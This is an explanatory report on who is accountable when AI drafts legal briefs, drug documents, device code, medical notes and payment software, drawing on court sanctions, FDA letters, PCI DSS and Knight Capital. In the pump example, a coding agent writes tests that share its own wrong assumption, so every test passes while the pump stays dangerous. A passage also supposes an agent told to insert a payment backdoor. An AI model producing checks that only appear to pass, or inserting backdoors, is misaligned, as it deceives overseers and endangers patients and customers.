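Two lawyers can each rely on the other to check a filing, just as a requester and a reviewer can with code. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case from December 2025 in which a partner used ChatGPT and said she knew that other partners would review her work. They did, but the lead lawyer did not think his final review included checking the cases. The other side found 14 places where a cited case did not support the claim. The court fined the firm $50,000 and an individual lawyer $10,000.

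A lawyer is still responsible for court papers when someone else files them through his account. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a New York case in which a lawyer let other people use his court login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. The magistrate judge recommended sanctions partly because the lawyer could not delegate his duties under Rule 11. By the same reasoning, a programmer might have to answer for what a coding agent does through her account, though no court in these cases decided that.

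The most severe well-documented ruling of 2026 is Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer had run the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. After the problem came to light, he filed two more papers with false citations, one of them in response to the court's demand for an explanation. On 5 February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, which shows that responsibility for a signature can extend to someone who did not sign. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

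The number of known cases is growing fast. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total in Charlotin's database at 712 in December 2025. Vaquill, which sells legal software, reported that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The database relies partly on volunteers and includes people who represent themselves, so it doesn't measure how often lawyers make this mistake. Some of the growth may come from judges and opponents looking harder.

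### How far the rulings support blaming the signer

The rulings strongly support holding the signer responsible, but invented citations are an easy case. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two, so the lawyer who signed the Flycatcher brief would have needed about two hours to check that all 60 cases existed. He could also have cited fewer cases or asked for more time. Because he could have discovered the problem and had control over the brief, trusting the software was a weak excuse.

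A reviewer with 2,000 lines of code has no comparable list to check. If the agent has left out a safeguard against charging customers twice, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. Rule 11's standard of "reasonable under the circumstances" would suit her better than a rule making her responsible for every fault. She would be judged on whether she made the checks that a competent reviewer could have made, and approving the change without opening it would count against her.

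Courts take limited control into account, but mostly when they choose the penalty. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports a Delaware ruling that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with false citations. The judge fined two of them $3,000 but did not fine the third, a local lawyer who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. A company could treat reviewers the same way by recording that an approval was inadequate without punishing a reviewer who had no time to do better.

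The rulings give less support to the idea that lawyers are crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent, since most of those punished had chosen to use the tool or could easily have checked its work. The English court's questions about supervision come closest to supporting it. The fines also don't prove that a duty to sign produces careful checking. The judge in Johnson v. Dunn doubted that fines and embarrassment were working because so many cases kept appearing, and the number has since grown much larger.

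### What a Linux sign-off certifies

Every contribution to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, must carry a "Signed-off-by" line. The kernel's documentation forbids AI agents to add this line. The person who adds it must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for the contribution. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool and model.

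The sign-off certifies less than the rule around it requires. It refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the contributor wrote the code or has the right to submit it under an open-source licence. The certificate covers where the code came from, not whether it works. A separate "Reviewed-by" line records a technical review but disclaims any guarantee.

| Recorded act | Who can do it | What it certifies |
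| --- | --- | --- |
| Presenting a court paper under Rule 11 | A lawyer, or a party without one | After reasonable inquiry, the arguments have legal support and the facts have or are likely to have evidence |
| "Signed-off-by" in Linux | A person | The contributor has the right to submit the code |
| "Reviewed-by" in Linux | A person who reviewed the code | The reviewer believes the change is sound, without guaranteeing that it works |
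| Approval of an ordinary pull request | Any authorised account, including some AI tools | Whatever the organisation says it means, which may be nothing specific |

Most companies use the vaguest form of approval. A reviewer who clicks "approve" may mean that she tested the change, that she read it, or that she has no objection. After an incident, her manager may assume she tested the change when she meant only that she had no objection. Farrag and Saber similarly argue that an approval records that somebody with authority acted, but not what that person understood.

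The Linux rule is clearer about who is responsible for the code, but it depends on contributors admitting that they used AI. Many are volunteers, so the project can do little more than reject their work or stop trusting them.

### Why an injured customer claims against the company

Suppose a reviewer approves a faulty change to a navigation app, and the app then directs a driver the wrong way down a motorway slip road. The injured driver will almost certainly claim against the company. He has a contract with it, he knows its name, and it probably has insurance. He may never learn who the reviewer was, and she could not afford to compensate him.

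Vicarious liability also makes the company pay for its employees' negligence at work, even if the company was careful. The driver could in principle sue the reviewer as well, but he would gain little. She is more likely to face a warning or dismissal from her employer. Regulators can add duties and penalties for particular industries. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) demands human clearance in drug manufacturing, and bank executives can face personal penalties.

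Hospitals work in much the same way. Holm and colleagues say that an English patient harmed by a doctor who followed wrong AI advice could sue the hospital trust, either as the doctor's employer or for failing to provide a safe system of care. The patient might also sue the AI system's developer, but working out who was at fault could be slow and expensive. They describe the doctor in their imagined emergency department as "set up" for the error, because the hospital told her to use the system and gave her little time to question it. They favour no-fault compensation, as in New Zealand, where a public scheme pays for unexpected treatment injuries without requiring patients to prove negligence. Such schemes tend to cost more, because more patients qualify, and critics worry that they weaken the incentive to be careful.

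### Software under the EU's new liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, will make some claims over faulty software easier. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run online. Lawyers disputed whether software on its own counted as a product under the 1985 directive, which the new one replaces.

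The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused him damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the navigation app was defective, the company therefore cannot defend itself by showing that a diligent engineer reviewed the change. A court can also order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. Review still matters to the company because it can prevent the injury.

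The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss. If an online shop charged a customer twice, the customer would need to rely on contract or consumer law, as would borrowers in a case like Moonwell's. Only individuals can claim, so a business that loses money because of its supplier's faulty code cannot use the directive either.

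Documents are harder to bring under the directive than code, because it does not treat information as a product. In a 2021 case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product. A doctor's letter with wrong advice probably wouldn't be one either. But the software that drafted the letter is a product, so a patient might claim against its manufacturer if she could show that the software was defective. The doctor's failure to catch the error would not reduce what the manufacturer owed her, although the manufacturer might recover some of the money from the hospital.

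It is less clear whether the company behind a coding agent would be liable for code that the agent wrote for someone else's product, and the courts will have to decide. The directive makes manufacturers of defective components liable as well as the maker of the finished product, but a coding agent is more like a tool used to make the product than a component of it. Contract terms that put all responsibility on the user would not stop an injured person from claiming against a company that the directive makes liable.

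Open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, which protects volunteers who contribute to Linux. A company that builds the same code into a product it sells can still be liable for defects in that code. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects introduced by updates they control. A major update can count as a new product, so the new rules may later apply to software first sold before December 2026.

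A directive mostly takes effect through national law, and each EU country has until 9 December 2026 to adopt this one. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. An individual generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company, so if a country adopts this one late, people injured there could be left with the old rules for a time. Countries can also differ on one important defence, which excuses a manufacturer if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a company could not meet it by showing that its own reviewer had only ten minutes.

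## Medical records, drug manufacturing and device software

A product liability claim starts after somebody has been hurt. The FDA can act sooner, because US rules for drug and device makers specify what a company must check and who must approve it. An inspector who finds that nobody reviewed a document can object even if no patient has complained.

### The Purolea warning letter

In October 2025, FDA investigators spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, sets out their findings. The firm had used AI agents to write its product specifications (the limits a drug must meet), its procedures, and its master production records, which contain the instructions for making each batch. It hoped these documents would satisfy the FDA's rules, but it had not reviewed them to make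 sure they did.

The firm had also sold its products without process validation, meaning data showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces a drug that meets its specifications. When the investigators raised this, the owner said she hadn't known it was required because the AI agent had never told her.

eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires US drug makers to have a quality control unit, the people with authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. Paragraph (c) also makes the unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Under eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, the unit must later approve the production records, which show what the workers actually did, before a batch leaves the factory.

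Neither rule mentions AI. The FDA applied paragraph (c) to the AI-written documents much as it could have to a consultant's. It added that if Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person from the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". That wording is broader than paragraph (c) because it would cover a chatbot's advice as well as a finished procedure. Warning letters are advisory, and this one was addressed to a single firm, but every US maker of finished drugs has the same duty under paragraph (c) and would be unwise to ignore the letter.

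Reviewing and clearing the AI's output might not have revealed the missing validation, because a reviewer can notice that procedures omit a legal requirement only if she already knows about it. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), the lawyer Kalie Richardson concludes that the FDA objected to the lack of review, not to AI drafting. She suspects that nobody at Purolea knew enough to recognise the AI's mistakes. Hubmayr, in *What You’re Not Told by AI*, blames automation bias, but if Richardson's suspicion is right, nobody at the firm could have done the checking anyway.

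### Why Purolea is not purely an AI case

The investigators also found insects, filth and leaves in the factory, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outdoors. The FDA listed several other violations:

- The firm released drugs without testing them for harmful microbes.
- It did not test its ingredients adequately and relied on suppliers' certificates that it had not verified.
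- Its quality unit did not make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release.
- It sold unapproved drugs for shingles and genital herpes.

The Purolea case can't show that AI made the firm's documents worse or anyone there less careful. The FDA would almost certainly have sent a warning letter even if the owner had written every document herself. A firm that skipped batch records and microbe tests might well have skipped reviewing human-written procedures too.

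The letter is still a useful precedent. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance*, it was the first FDA warning letter about a company using AI as a compliance tool. Earlier letters about AI dealt with whether an AI product was itself a medical device.

### How good the review must be

The FDA told Purolea that it had to review the documents to ensure they were "accurate and actually compliant", but the letter doesn't explain how to do this. It sets no minimum reading time and no share of errors that a reviewer must catch, and it doesn't explain how a firm could prove that a review was thorough. The closest rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), requires people who make drugs to have suitable education, training and experience.

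Suppose two firms each have an AI system draft 40 procedures. A specialist at one firm spends a month comparing them with the regulations, while a manager at the other signs all 40 in an afternoon. Both firms can show an inspector 40 approvals. The inspector could tell the firms apart by finding a mistake in a procedure, or by asking the person who signed it to explain why a particular limit is safe. Hubmayr suggests that companies ask their contractors how the quality record shows that a person reviewed the AI's output. A record of the errors the reviewer corrected would be better evidence than a signature, although a reviewer who found no errors would still have little evidence of the review.

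### Safety classes for device software

Medical devices have their own quality rule in the United States, and a new version took effect on 2 February 2026. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) explains that the rule now incorporates ISO 13485, the international standard for how device makers manage quality. The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar, so a company that checked its software properly before February should not have to change much.

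However, the FDA's investigators can now read more of a company's records. The old rule exempted internal audits, supplier audits and management review reports, but the new one does not. If an internal audit finds that engineers approve a coding agent's changes without reading them, an investigator can ask to see the audit report. That gives managers a reason to fix the problem, though it may tempt some auditors to write less candidly.

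Detailed expectations for software come from another international standard, IEC 62304. It is voluntary in the United States, but the FDA recognises it, and most device makers follow it. RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device* describes it as setting out the processes, activities and tasks for developing and maintaining medical software. The amount of work depends on how much harm a fault could do, after allowing for safeguards outside the software:

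| Class | Worst likely harm | Main records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | None, or the outside safeguards make the risk acceptable | Development plan, software requirements, tests of the whole system, approved changes, released version |
| B | An injury that is not serious | All of the above, plus the software's overall design, checks of its individual parts, tests of the parts working together, and links from each hazard to its safeguard and the check on that safeguard |
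| C | Death or serious injury | All of the above, plus a detailed design of each part and stricter criteria for accepting it |

*Assessing Support for Industry Standards in Reference Medical Software Architectures* (2021) quotes two clauses of IEC 62304. One requires the manufacturer to evaluate and approve requests to change released software, and applies to all three safety classes (A, B and C). The other requires a plan for testing the parts of the software as they are combined, and applies only to B and C. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Medical Device Software Guide* reports a proposal for two levels of rigour in a future edition, so the classes may change.

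The standard also expects traceability, a documented link from each requirement to the tests that check it. AI can make these links harder to maintain because, as *ReqToCode* (2026) points out, AI-generated code usually has no link to any requirement unless a developer adds one. The paper proposes a system in which code fails to build unless it refers to a valid requirement, whoever wrote it. This would catch a missing link, but an agent could still cite the right requirement in code that doesn't meet it.

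### A device that contains AI and a device that AI programmed

People often use "AI medical device" for two different kinds of product. An app that looks for tumours in scans may contain a trained model, and its answers then depend on what the model learned. An infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate, may contain no AI even if a coding agent wrote all its software. In use, the pump does the same arithmetic as one that people programmed.

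Regulators have written far more about devices that contain AI than about device software written by AI. BioT's *Vibe Coding in Medical Devices* lists some of the extra work that devices containing AI involve, such as agreeing a plan with the FDA in advance for updating the model and, in Europe, meeting the duties under the AI Act. For ordinary software that AI wrote, it directs companies to IEC 62304 and to general standards for secure development.

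It is less clear whether those general standards are enough. *AI‐coded radiation therapy software requires unique quality assurance* (Witztum, Wang and Wang, 2026) is a debate between two medical physicists, the specialists responsible for the safety of radiation equipment in hospitals. Yi Wang argues that existing rules already cover AI-written code, because manufacturers have to test their software however it was written. He notes that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI in devices has no special rule for code written with AI. Alon Witztum replies that the FDA made no such rule because it never considered the question; the guidance deals with devices in which AI performs a clinical function.

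Witztum is right about what the guidance covers, but whether a special rule is needed is a separate question. Wang's best argument against one is that accidents have not risen as AI coding tools have spread. Witztum answers that nobody could detect a rise, because vendors don't have to disclose that AI wrote their code and no system sorts incidents by whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The lack of a visible rise is therefore weak evidence of safety, though it is some evidence against a very large increase in harm.

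Despite their titles, the two agree that the manufacturer should deal with AI's mistakes in commercial software, since hospitals cannot see the code. Both also accept that software written inside a hospital is a separate problem. A physicist who asks an AI system for a script to check treatment plans may also be the script's only reviewer and its user. Witztum points out that this physicist has no manufacturer or FDA reviewer to back her up.

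### What companies and hospitals have documented

There is little guidance or published experience on AI-written device code. Witztum says his field has not yet agreed on a standard way to use such code safely, and Wang says professional societies still have to define how to validate AI-assisted tools made in hospitals. Most of the practical advice comes from firms that sell help with regulation or device development.

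ISO 13485 requires device makers to validate the software they use in their quality processes, meaning that they must show it is fit for that use. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, argues that a company can skip this for a tool that writes product code, provided that reviews, tests and other checks fully verify the code. It is more cautious about AI-written test code, because companies rarely test their test code, and it wants companies to validate tools that write test plans.

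This exemption assumes that people do the checking. The institute admits that developers tend to check a tool's code less carefully once they are used to it being good, and it recommends training and asking reviewers for concrete findings. If this tendency is as common as the first GitHub study suggested, the exemption would be least justified for the tools a company uses most. The institute also says that manufacturers usually don't let AI generate critical algorithms, which would limit the damage, but it gives no figures.

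Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) is more optimistic. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI system and accepting its code with little or no editing. Innolitics, which sells FDA consulting, proposes keeping a vibe-coded prototype and surrounding it with code that rejects bad inputs and implausible outputs. Its engineers would then document the requirements, analyse the hazards and test the whole system. Innolitics also proposes limiting the length and complexity of what an agent may write, and having a person sign off each set of changes against agreed criteria.

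Innolitics argues that the FDA accepted earlier changes in how people build software, such as working in short cycles. The process it describes for turning a heart-failure prototype into a compliant device could work, but the example is hypothetical, and Innolitics doesn't identify any of the cleared devices it lists as having AI-written code.

*AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management* (Wang, Beaudry and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. A physicist with no experience of web development used Claude Code to replace an obsolete program that kept track of radioactive seeds, which doctors implant to treat tumours. The AI system wrote the code, and the physicist worked through a cycle of planning, reviewing, executing, verifying and giving feedback. An inventory program is a sensible place to start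 because staff can check its records by counting the seeds, but it is poor evidence about software that calculates a dose.

StarFish Medical's *What Is “Vibe Coding” and Should I Use It* similarly recommends AI coding for small, contained tasks that people can easily review. Without those limits, a clinician may put software into use that she cannot explain or reliably change, which *The VIBE-HI framework* calls "comprehension abdication".

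### One change to a dose calculation

An invented change to an infusion pump illustrates what people would have to understand. The nurse enters the prescribed dose and the patient's weight, and the pump works out how fast to run:

rate = dose × weight × 60 / concentration

The rate is in millilitres per hour, the dose in micrograms per kilogram per minute, the weight in kilograms and the concentration in micrograms per millilitre. For a 70 kg patient, a dose of 0.1 and a concentration of 16, the pump should run at about 26 ml an hour.

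Some hospitals weigh patients in pounds, so the manufacturer asks a coding agent to let nurses choose either unit. The agent adds a switch beside the weight, but its code converts pounds to kilograms only when the nurse types the number, not when she changes the unit afterwards. Suppose she types 154, notices that the switch is set to kilograms and moves it to pounds. The screen correctly shows 154 pounds (70 kg), but the software still has 154 kg in memory and runs the pump at about 58 ml an hour, 2.2 times the intended rate. With a powerful heart drug, that could kill the patient, so the calculation belongs in class C unless something outside the software would prevent the overdose.

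The middle column of this table lists typical records under IEC 62304. The last column describes understanding that the standard does not require, but without it the records would be worth little.

| Step | What the company records | What a person must be able to explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement | The approved request, the new requirement and the hazard of a wrong weight | Why the weight on the screen and the weight in the calculation must always match |
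| Code | The changed lines and the design they follow | When the conversion happens, and what the software stores if the nurse switches units |
| Test | The cases, the expected rates and the results | Where the expected rates came from, and which mistakes the cases would expose |
| Review | The reviewer's name, her findings and her approval | What she worked out herself, and what she accepted from the agent or the tests |
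| Release | The version, the test results, the known faults and the final approval | Why any remaining faults are acceptable, and how hospitals would get a correction |

The agent could also write the tests. If it assumes that nurses always choose the unit first, its tests will use the same order and all pass. The company's traceability records would then be complete, with the requirement linked to code and the code linked to a passing test, but the pump would still be dangerous.

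Witztum warns that a poor prompt can produce both faulty code and a test built on the same mistake. Wang answers that human programmers who write their own tests can do the same, and that the established remedy is to have somebody else do the testing. He cites FDA principles from 2002 that recommend independent review, especially for riskier software. In the pump example, a tester who had never seen the agent's code could calculate the right rates by hand and try every order of typing and switching. She would probably find the fault within minutes. A second AI system might also find it, but it could repeat the assumption if it started from the same vague request.

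### Signing a note that AI drafted

A doctor's note about a consultation can't be put through a test like the pump's, because often only the doctor and patient were present for what it records. US hospitals that participate in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, must have the person responsible for the care authenticate each entry in the record, usually with an electronic signature. If an AI system drafted the note, signing it makes it the doctor's account of the consultation, just as if she had typed it.

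The signature covers several kinds of statement, which need different checks:

| Part of the note | Example | What the doctor vouches for | How she can check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | "No drug allergies" | The patient told her this | Her memory, a recording or the patient |
| Examination | "Lungs clear" | She listened and heard nothing abnormal | Mostly her memory |
| Assessment | "Probably asthma" | This is her judgement | Thinking through the alternatives |
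| Plan | "Start an inhaler, review in two weeks" | This is what she decided | Comparing it with what she ordered |

An AI scribe mainly affects the first two rows. If it adds "lungs clear" because such notes usually contain the phrase, and the doctor signs, the record shows an examination she never did. Other tools complete the doctor's sentences as she types. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, which discusses such tools in eye clinics, says they can generate a management plan. The doctor may then be signing a decision she had not made until the software suggested it, so she has to judge the treatment as well as the wording.

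The same paper compares these tools with AI programming assistants and concludes that AI is safe to use when people can easily identify and contain its errors. That is true of a misspelled dressing name in a note but not of a missing allergy, which the next doctor may carry over by copying the note into her own. A patient may question a mistaken reply, but a pharmacist who reads the note a year later has no reason to doubt it.

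A doctor who reads an AI-drafted note before seeing her next patient can check it against a fresh memory of the visit. If she signs 20 notes at the end of the day, she can still judge whether each one is plausible, but she may no longer remember which patient mentioned penicillin. Her signature makes her accountable for the note either way, but other staff cannot tell from it how carefully she checked.

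### When California drops the AI notice

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their clinical information. These messages must include a notice that AI generated them and instructions for reaching a person.

Subdivision (b) of the law, which Legalfina's *Section § 1339.75* reproduces, removes both duties if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. According to the Medical Board of California (2024), legislators added this exemption by amendment while the bill was still under debate. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) adds that messages about appointments and bills fall outside the law altogether. The rules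 work out like this:

| Message | Must the patient see an AI notice? |
| --- | --- |
| AI writes medical advice and the clinic sends it automatically | Yes |
| AI writes medical advice and an unlicensed receptionist checks it | Yes |
| AI writes medical advice and a doctor reads and reviews it | No |
| AI writes medical advice and a doctor presses send without reading it | Yes, but the clinic may not know that she didn't read it |
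| AI writes an appointment reminder | No |

The exemption is easy to miss. In August 2026 the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, summarised the law as requiring a notice on AI-generated clinical messages and did not mention the exemption. A patient who read that summary could wrongly conclude that her doctor personally wrote any message without a notice.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A doctor who has read a reply and agrees with it has made it her own advice, and the patient can hold her responsible for it. If messages a doctor had checked also carried a warning, patients might stop noticing the warnings on messages that no person had checked. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have a doctor look at the draft.

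But the law accepts review in place of disclosure without defining how careful the review must be. Doctors in the simulation missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. If a doctor in California read such a draft and missed the error, the patient would get wrong advice without a notice. A notice might lead the patient to question the advice or call the clinic, though the simulation did not test whether patients catch errors that doctors miss.

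Enforcement would be difficult too. The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over doctors who break the law, and separate rules cover licensed clinics and hospitals. To show that a doctor had not read a message, an investigator would need something like the hospital's log of when she opened the draft and when she sent it. A gap of three seconds would be strong evidence that she hadn't read a long reply, but a gap of thirty seconds would prove very little either way. A clinic could avoid relying on the exemption by telling patients about the AI draft even when a doctor has reviewed it, since the law doesn't forbid this.

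## Payment, banking and trading software

A programmer who changes card-payment software may need two other people to approve the change, whereas a doctor in California is allowed to review her own AI-drafted message. Companies that store, process or transmit card details must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The big card companies founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the standard, and they enforce it mostly through contracts.

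### Three people for one change

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires a company to look for security weaknesses in software it writes or commissions for its own use before releasing it (Requirement 6.2.3). This review can be manual, automated or both.

For manual reviews, requirement 6.2.3.1 also says that someone other than the "originating code author" must review the change, and that this reviewer must know about secure coding and how to review code. Management must also review and approve the change before release. A person counts as management if the company has formally made them accountable for releases and they neither wrote the code nor did the code review.

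Under separation of duties, different people write, review and approve a change. For example, if a programmer adds the unique number that stops an online shop from charging customers twice, a colleague reads her change and a release manager approves it. The Council's reasons for this are that an experienced second reader may catch errors the author missed, and that a dishonest employee would need an accomplice to hide what she had done.

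The manager may add less scrutiny than the three names suggest. The requirement is for management to review the change, but the Council's guidance describes the purpose as "management approval that the code was reviewed". A manager who follows the guidance could approve the change without opening the code herself, as long as she confirms that the colleague reviewed it.

### Whether the requester counts as the author

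The standard does not define the "originating code author" of a change that a coding agent wrote. If the agent is the author, the requester is free to be the independent reviewer. If the requester is the author, she is not:

| Who checks the agent's change | If the agent is the author | If the requester is the author |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The requester reviews it and a release manager approves it | Allowed, with two people | Not allowed |
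| A colleague reviews it and the requester approves it as release manager | Allowed, with two people | Not allowed |
| A colleague reviews it and a release manager approves it | Allowed, with three people | Allowed, with three people |
| Only an automated tool reviews it | 6.2.3.1 does not apply | 6.2.3.1 does not apply |

The Council's reasons for separating duties support treating the requester, rather than the agent, as the author. The argument for treating the agent as the author is that it wrote the code and the requester may be reading it for the first time. But a dishonest requester could then tell an agent to add a backdoor to the payment system and approve the change herself. If the manager only confirmed that a review had taken place, she would not need an accomplice. Even an honest requester is a weak check on mistakes in her own request.

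The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* state that AI systems cannot take on responsibility, so they should not give management-level approvals. The guidance also says a company should log what an AI system does and hold one person responsible for it. The requester is the obvious candidate, which would make her more like an author than an independent reviewer. However, the guidance does not name her, and a company could choose someone else, so it remains unsettled whether she can count as an independent reviewer.

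Treating the requester as the author is the safer reading, since it preserves both of the Council's reasons for the rule. The assessor who checks the company's compliance may have to decide whether to read the rule this way. Assessors may use AI to review documents, but the PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) leaves the critical judgements to a human lead assessor. Until the Council answers the question itself, two assessors could reach different conclusions.

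The bottom row of the table may matter more as AI reviewers improve. The two-person conditions apply only to manual review, so a company that replaced its human reviewers with an AI tool could avoid them. It would still have to authorise each change and separate the people who build the software from those who control the live system. The Council advises against automating the whole route from writing to release without a human in the loop, but this advice is not binding. The Council also accepts that a person might give blanket approval for software patches in advance if the risk is low enough.

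### The backlog of a million lines

The payment-card standard calls code review "a tiring process". The Council recommends that reviewers read small amounts of code at a time, in applications they know, and that companies monitor reviewers' workload. These are good practices, not requirements, and they are hard to follow when the amount of code grows tenfold.

One financial company reportedly produced code faster than it could review it after adopting the coding agent Cursor. Its output rose from 25,000 lines a month to 250,000, and a million lines were soon waiting for review. A New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *The Big Bang* (2026), attributes these figures to Joni Klippert, chief executive of StackHawk, a security start-up that was working with the company. Klippert did not name the company in the article, and her business benefits if people worry about unreviewed code,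 so the account needs independent confirmation.

The numbers are at least consistent with each other. If the reviewers kept reading 25,000 lines a month, the backlog would grow by 225,000 a month and reach a million in about four and a half months. To see what clearing it might take, assume that a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour and has 150 working hours a month:

| | Lines | Reviewing time |
| --- | --- | --- |
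| Old monthly output | 25,000 | About half of one person's month |
| New monthly output | 250,000 | Between five and six people, full time |
| Backlog | 1,000,000 | About 22 months for one person |

Many of the new lines could be tests or repetitive code that a reviewer can read faster. The article also does not make clear whether the company had already put any of the million lines into use. If the code belonged to a payment-card system, requirement 6.2.3 would have obliged the company to review it before release, though an automated scan could have met that requirement.

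Two other reports suggest that financial companies now use AI for a lot of their code, but both come from companies that sell the tools. A Cursor executive told SiliconANGLE (2026) that a large insurer had gone from about 150,000 lines of code a week to 800,000. Anthropic's *How Satispay's engineers write 75% of their code with Claude* describes an Italian payment network that modernised a core payment service in under four days, when the estimate was four weeks. Neither figure measures how well people checked the code.

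### Approvals as audit evidence

In the United States, a recorded approval can also help support a company's published accounts. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess their financial reporting controls every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test the controls.

Many figures in a company's accounts come straight from software. A bank cannot recalculate the interest on a million loans by hand, so it relies on the program and on controls over who may change it. The magazine CFO quotes guidance on computer controls from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises auditors. According to the guidance, a weakness in a computer control can undermine other controls that are meant to catch accounting errors, even if it is not meant to catch them itself.

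Suppose a bank requires a second person to approve every change to the program that calculates interest. Its code system records who approved each change and when. An auditor picks 25 of the year's 1,000 changes and checks that someone other than the author approved each one before release.

Checking the records for a random sample of 25 of the 1,000 changes is a good way to find missing approvals. If 10% of the changes had no approval, the sample would include at least one of them about 93% of the time (1 − 0.9^25). But if people had approved all 1,000 changes without reading any of them, all 25 records would still look perfect.

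Drawing on the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), the Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents audit firms, warned that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a control works. It advised auditors to check how the reviewer found and investigated significant differences, and what she concluded. This advice concerns managers who compare financial figures with what they expected, but the same reasoning applies to code review. An auditor could look for a reviewer's questions, a test she ran or a change she rejected.

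Those traces are also imperfect, because a careless reviewer can paste in comments from an AI tool. If auditors began counting comments, reviewers would presumably write more of them.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

The best-documented failure in trading software happened at Knight Capital in 2012, before coding agents existed. The US broker accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong with the firm's order router, the program that sent customers' orders to the market.

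Knight was adding code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, or on/off setting, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 it moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already bought or sold, and did not test whether Power Peg would still stop once an order was filled.

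From 27 July 2012, Knight copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when it had filled them.

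In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. Knight lost more than $460 million.

A reviewer could have read every line of the new code without learning that it was missing from the eighth server. The reuse of the old flag was visible in the code, and somebody who remembered Power Peg might have objected. But the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. Comparing eight servers is also much easier than looking for a missing safeguard in thousands of lines of code. As with Moonwell's false price, the error was easier to find in the running system than in the code.

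Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails before the market opened, all containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

In the Knight case, the SEC also treated a defective certificate as a separate violation. A US rule on market access requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's risk controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, which is a weaker claim. He didn't notice the difference, and a report he had received, with certifications from eight senior employees, contained a similar mistake.

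The SEC fined Knight $12 million, far less than its trading loss, and made it hire an independent consultant to examine how it developed and installed software. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. It was the only respondent, so this order did not penalize the technician or the chief executive.

### The fine on TSB's technology chief

British regulators have fined a senior executive for poor oversight of a failed software project. In April 2018 the bank TSB, which had about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform over one weekend. The customer data was transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch technology. The direct causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding.

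TSB had hired SABIS, the technology arm of its Spanish parent bank, to build and run the platform. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for overseeing SABIS and had previously run its Spanish company.

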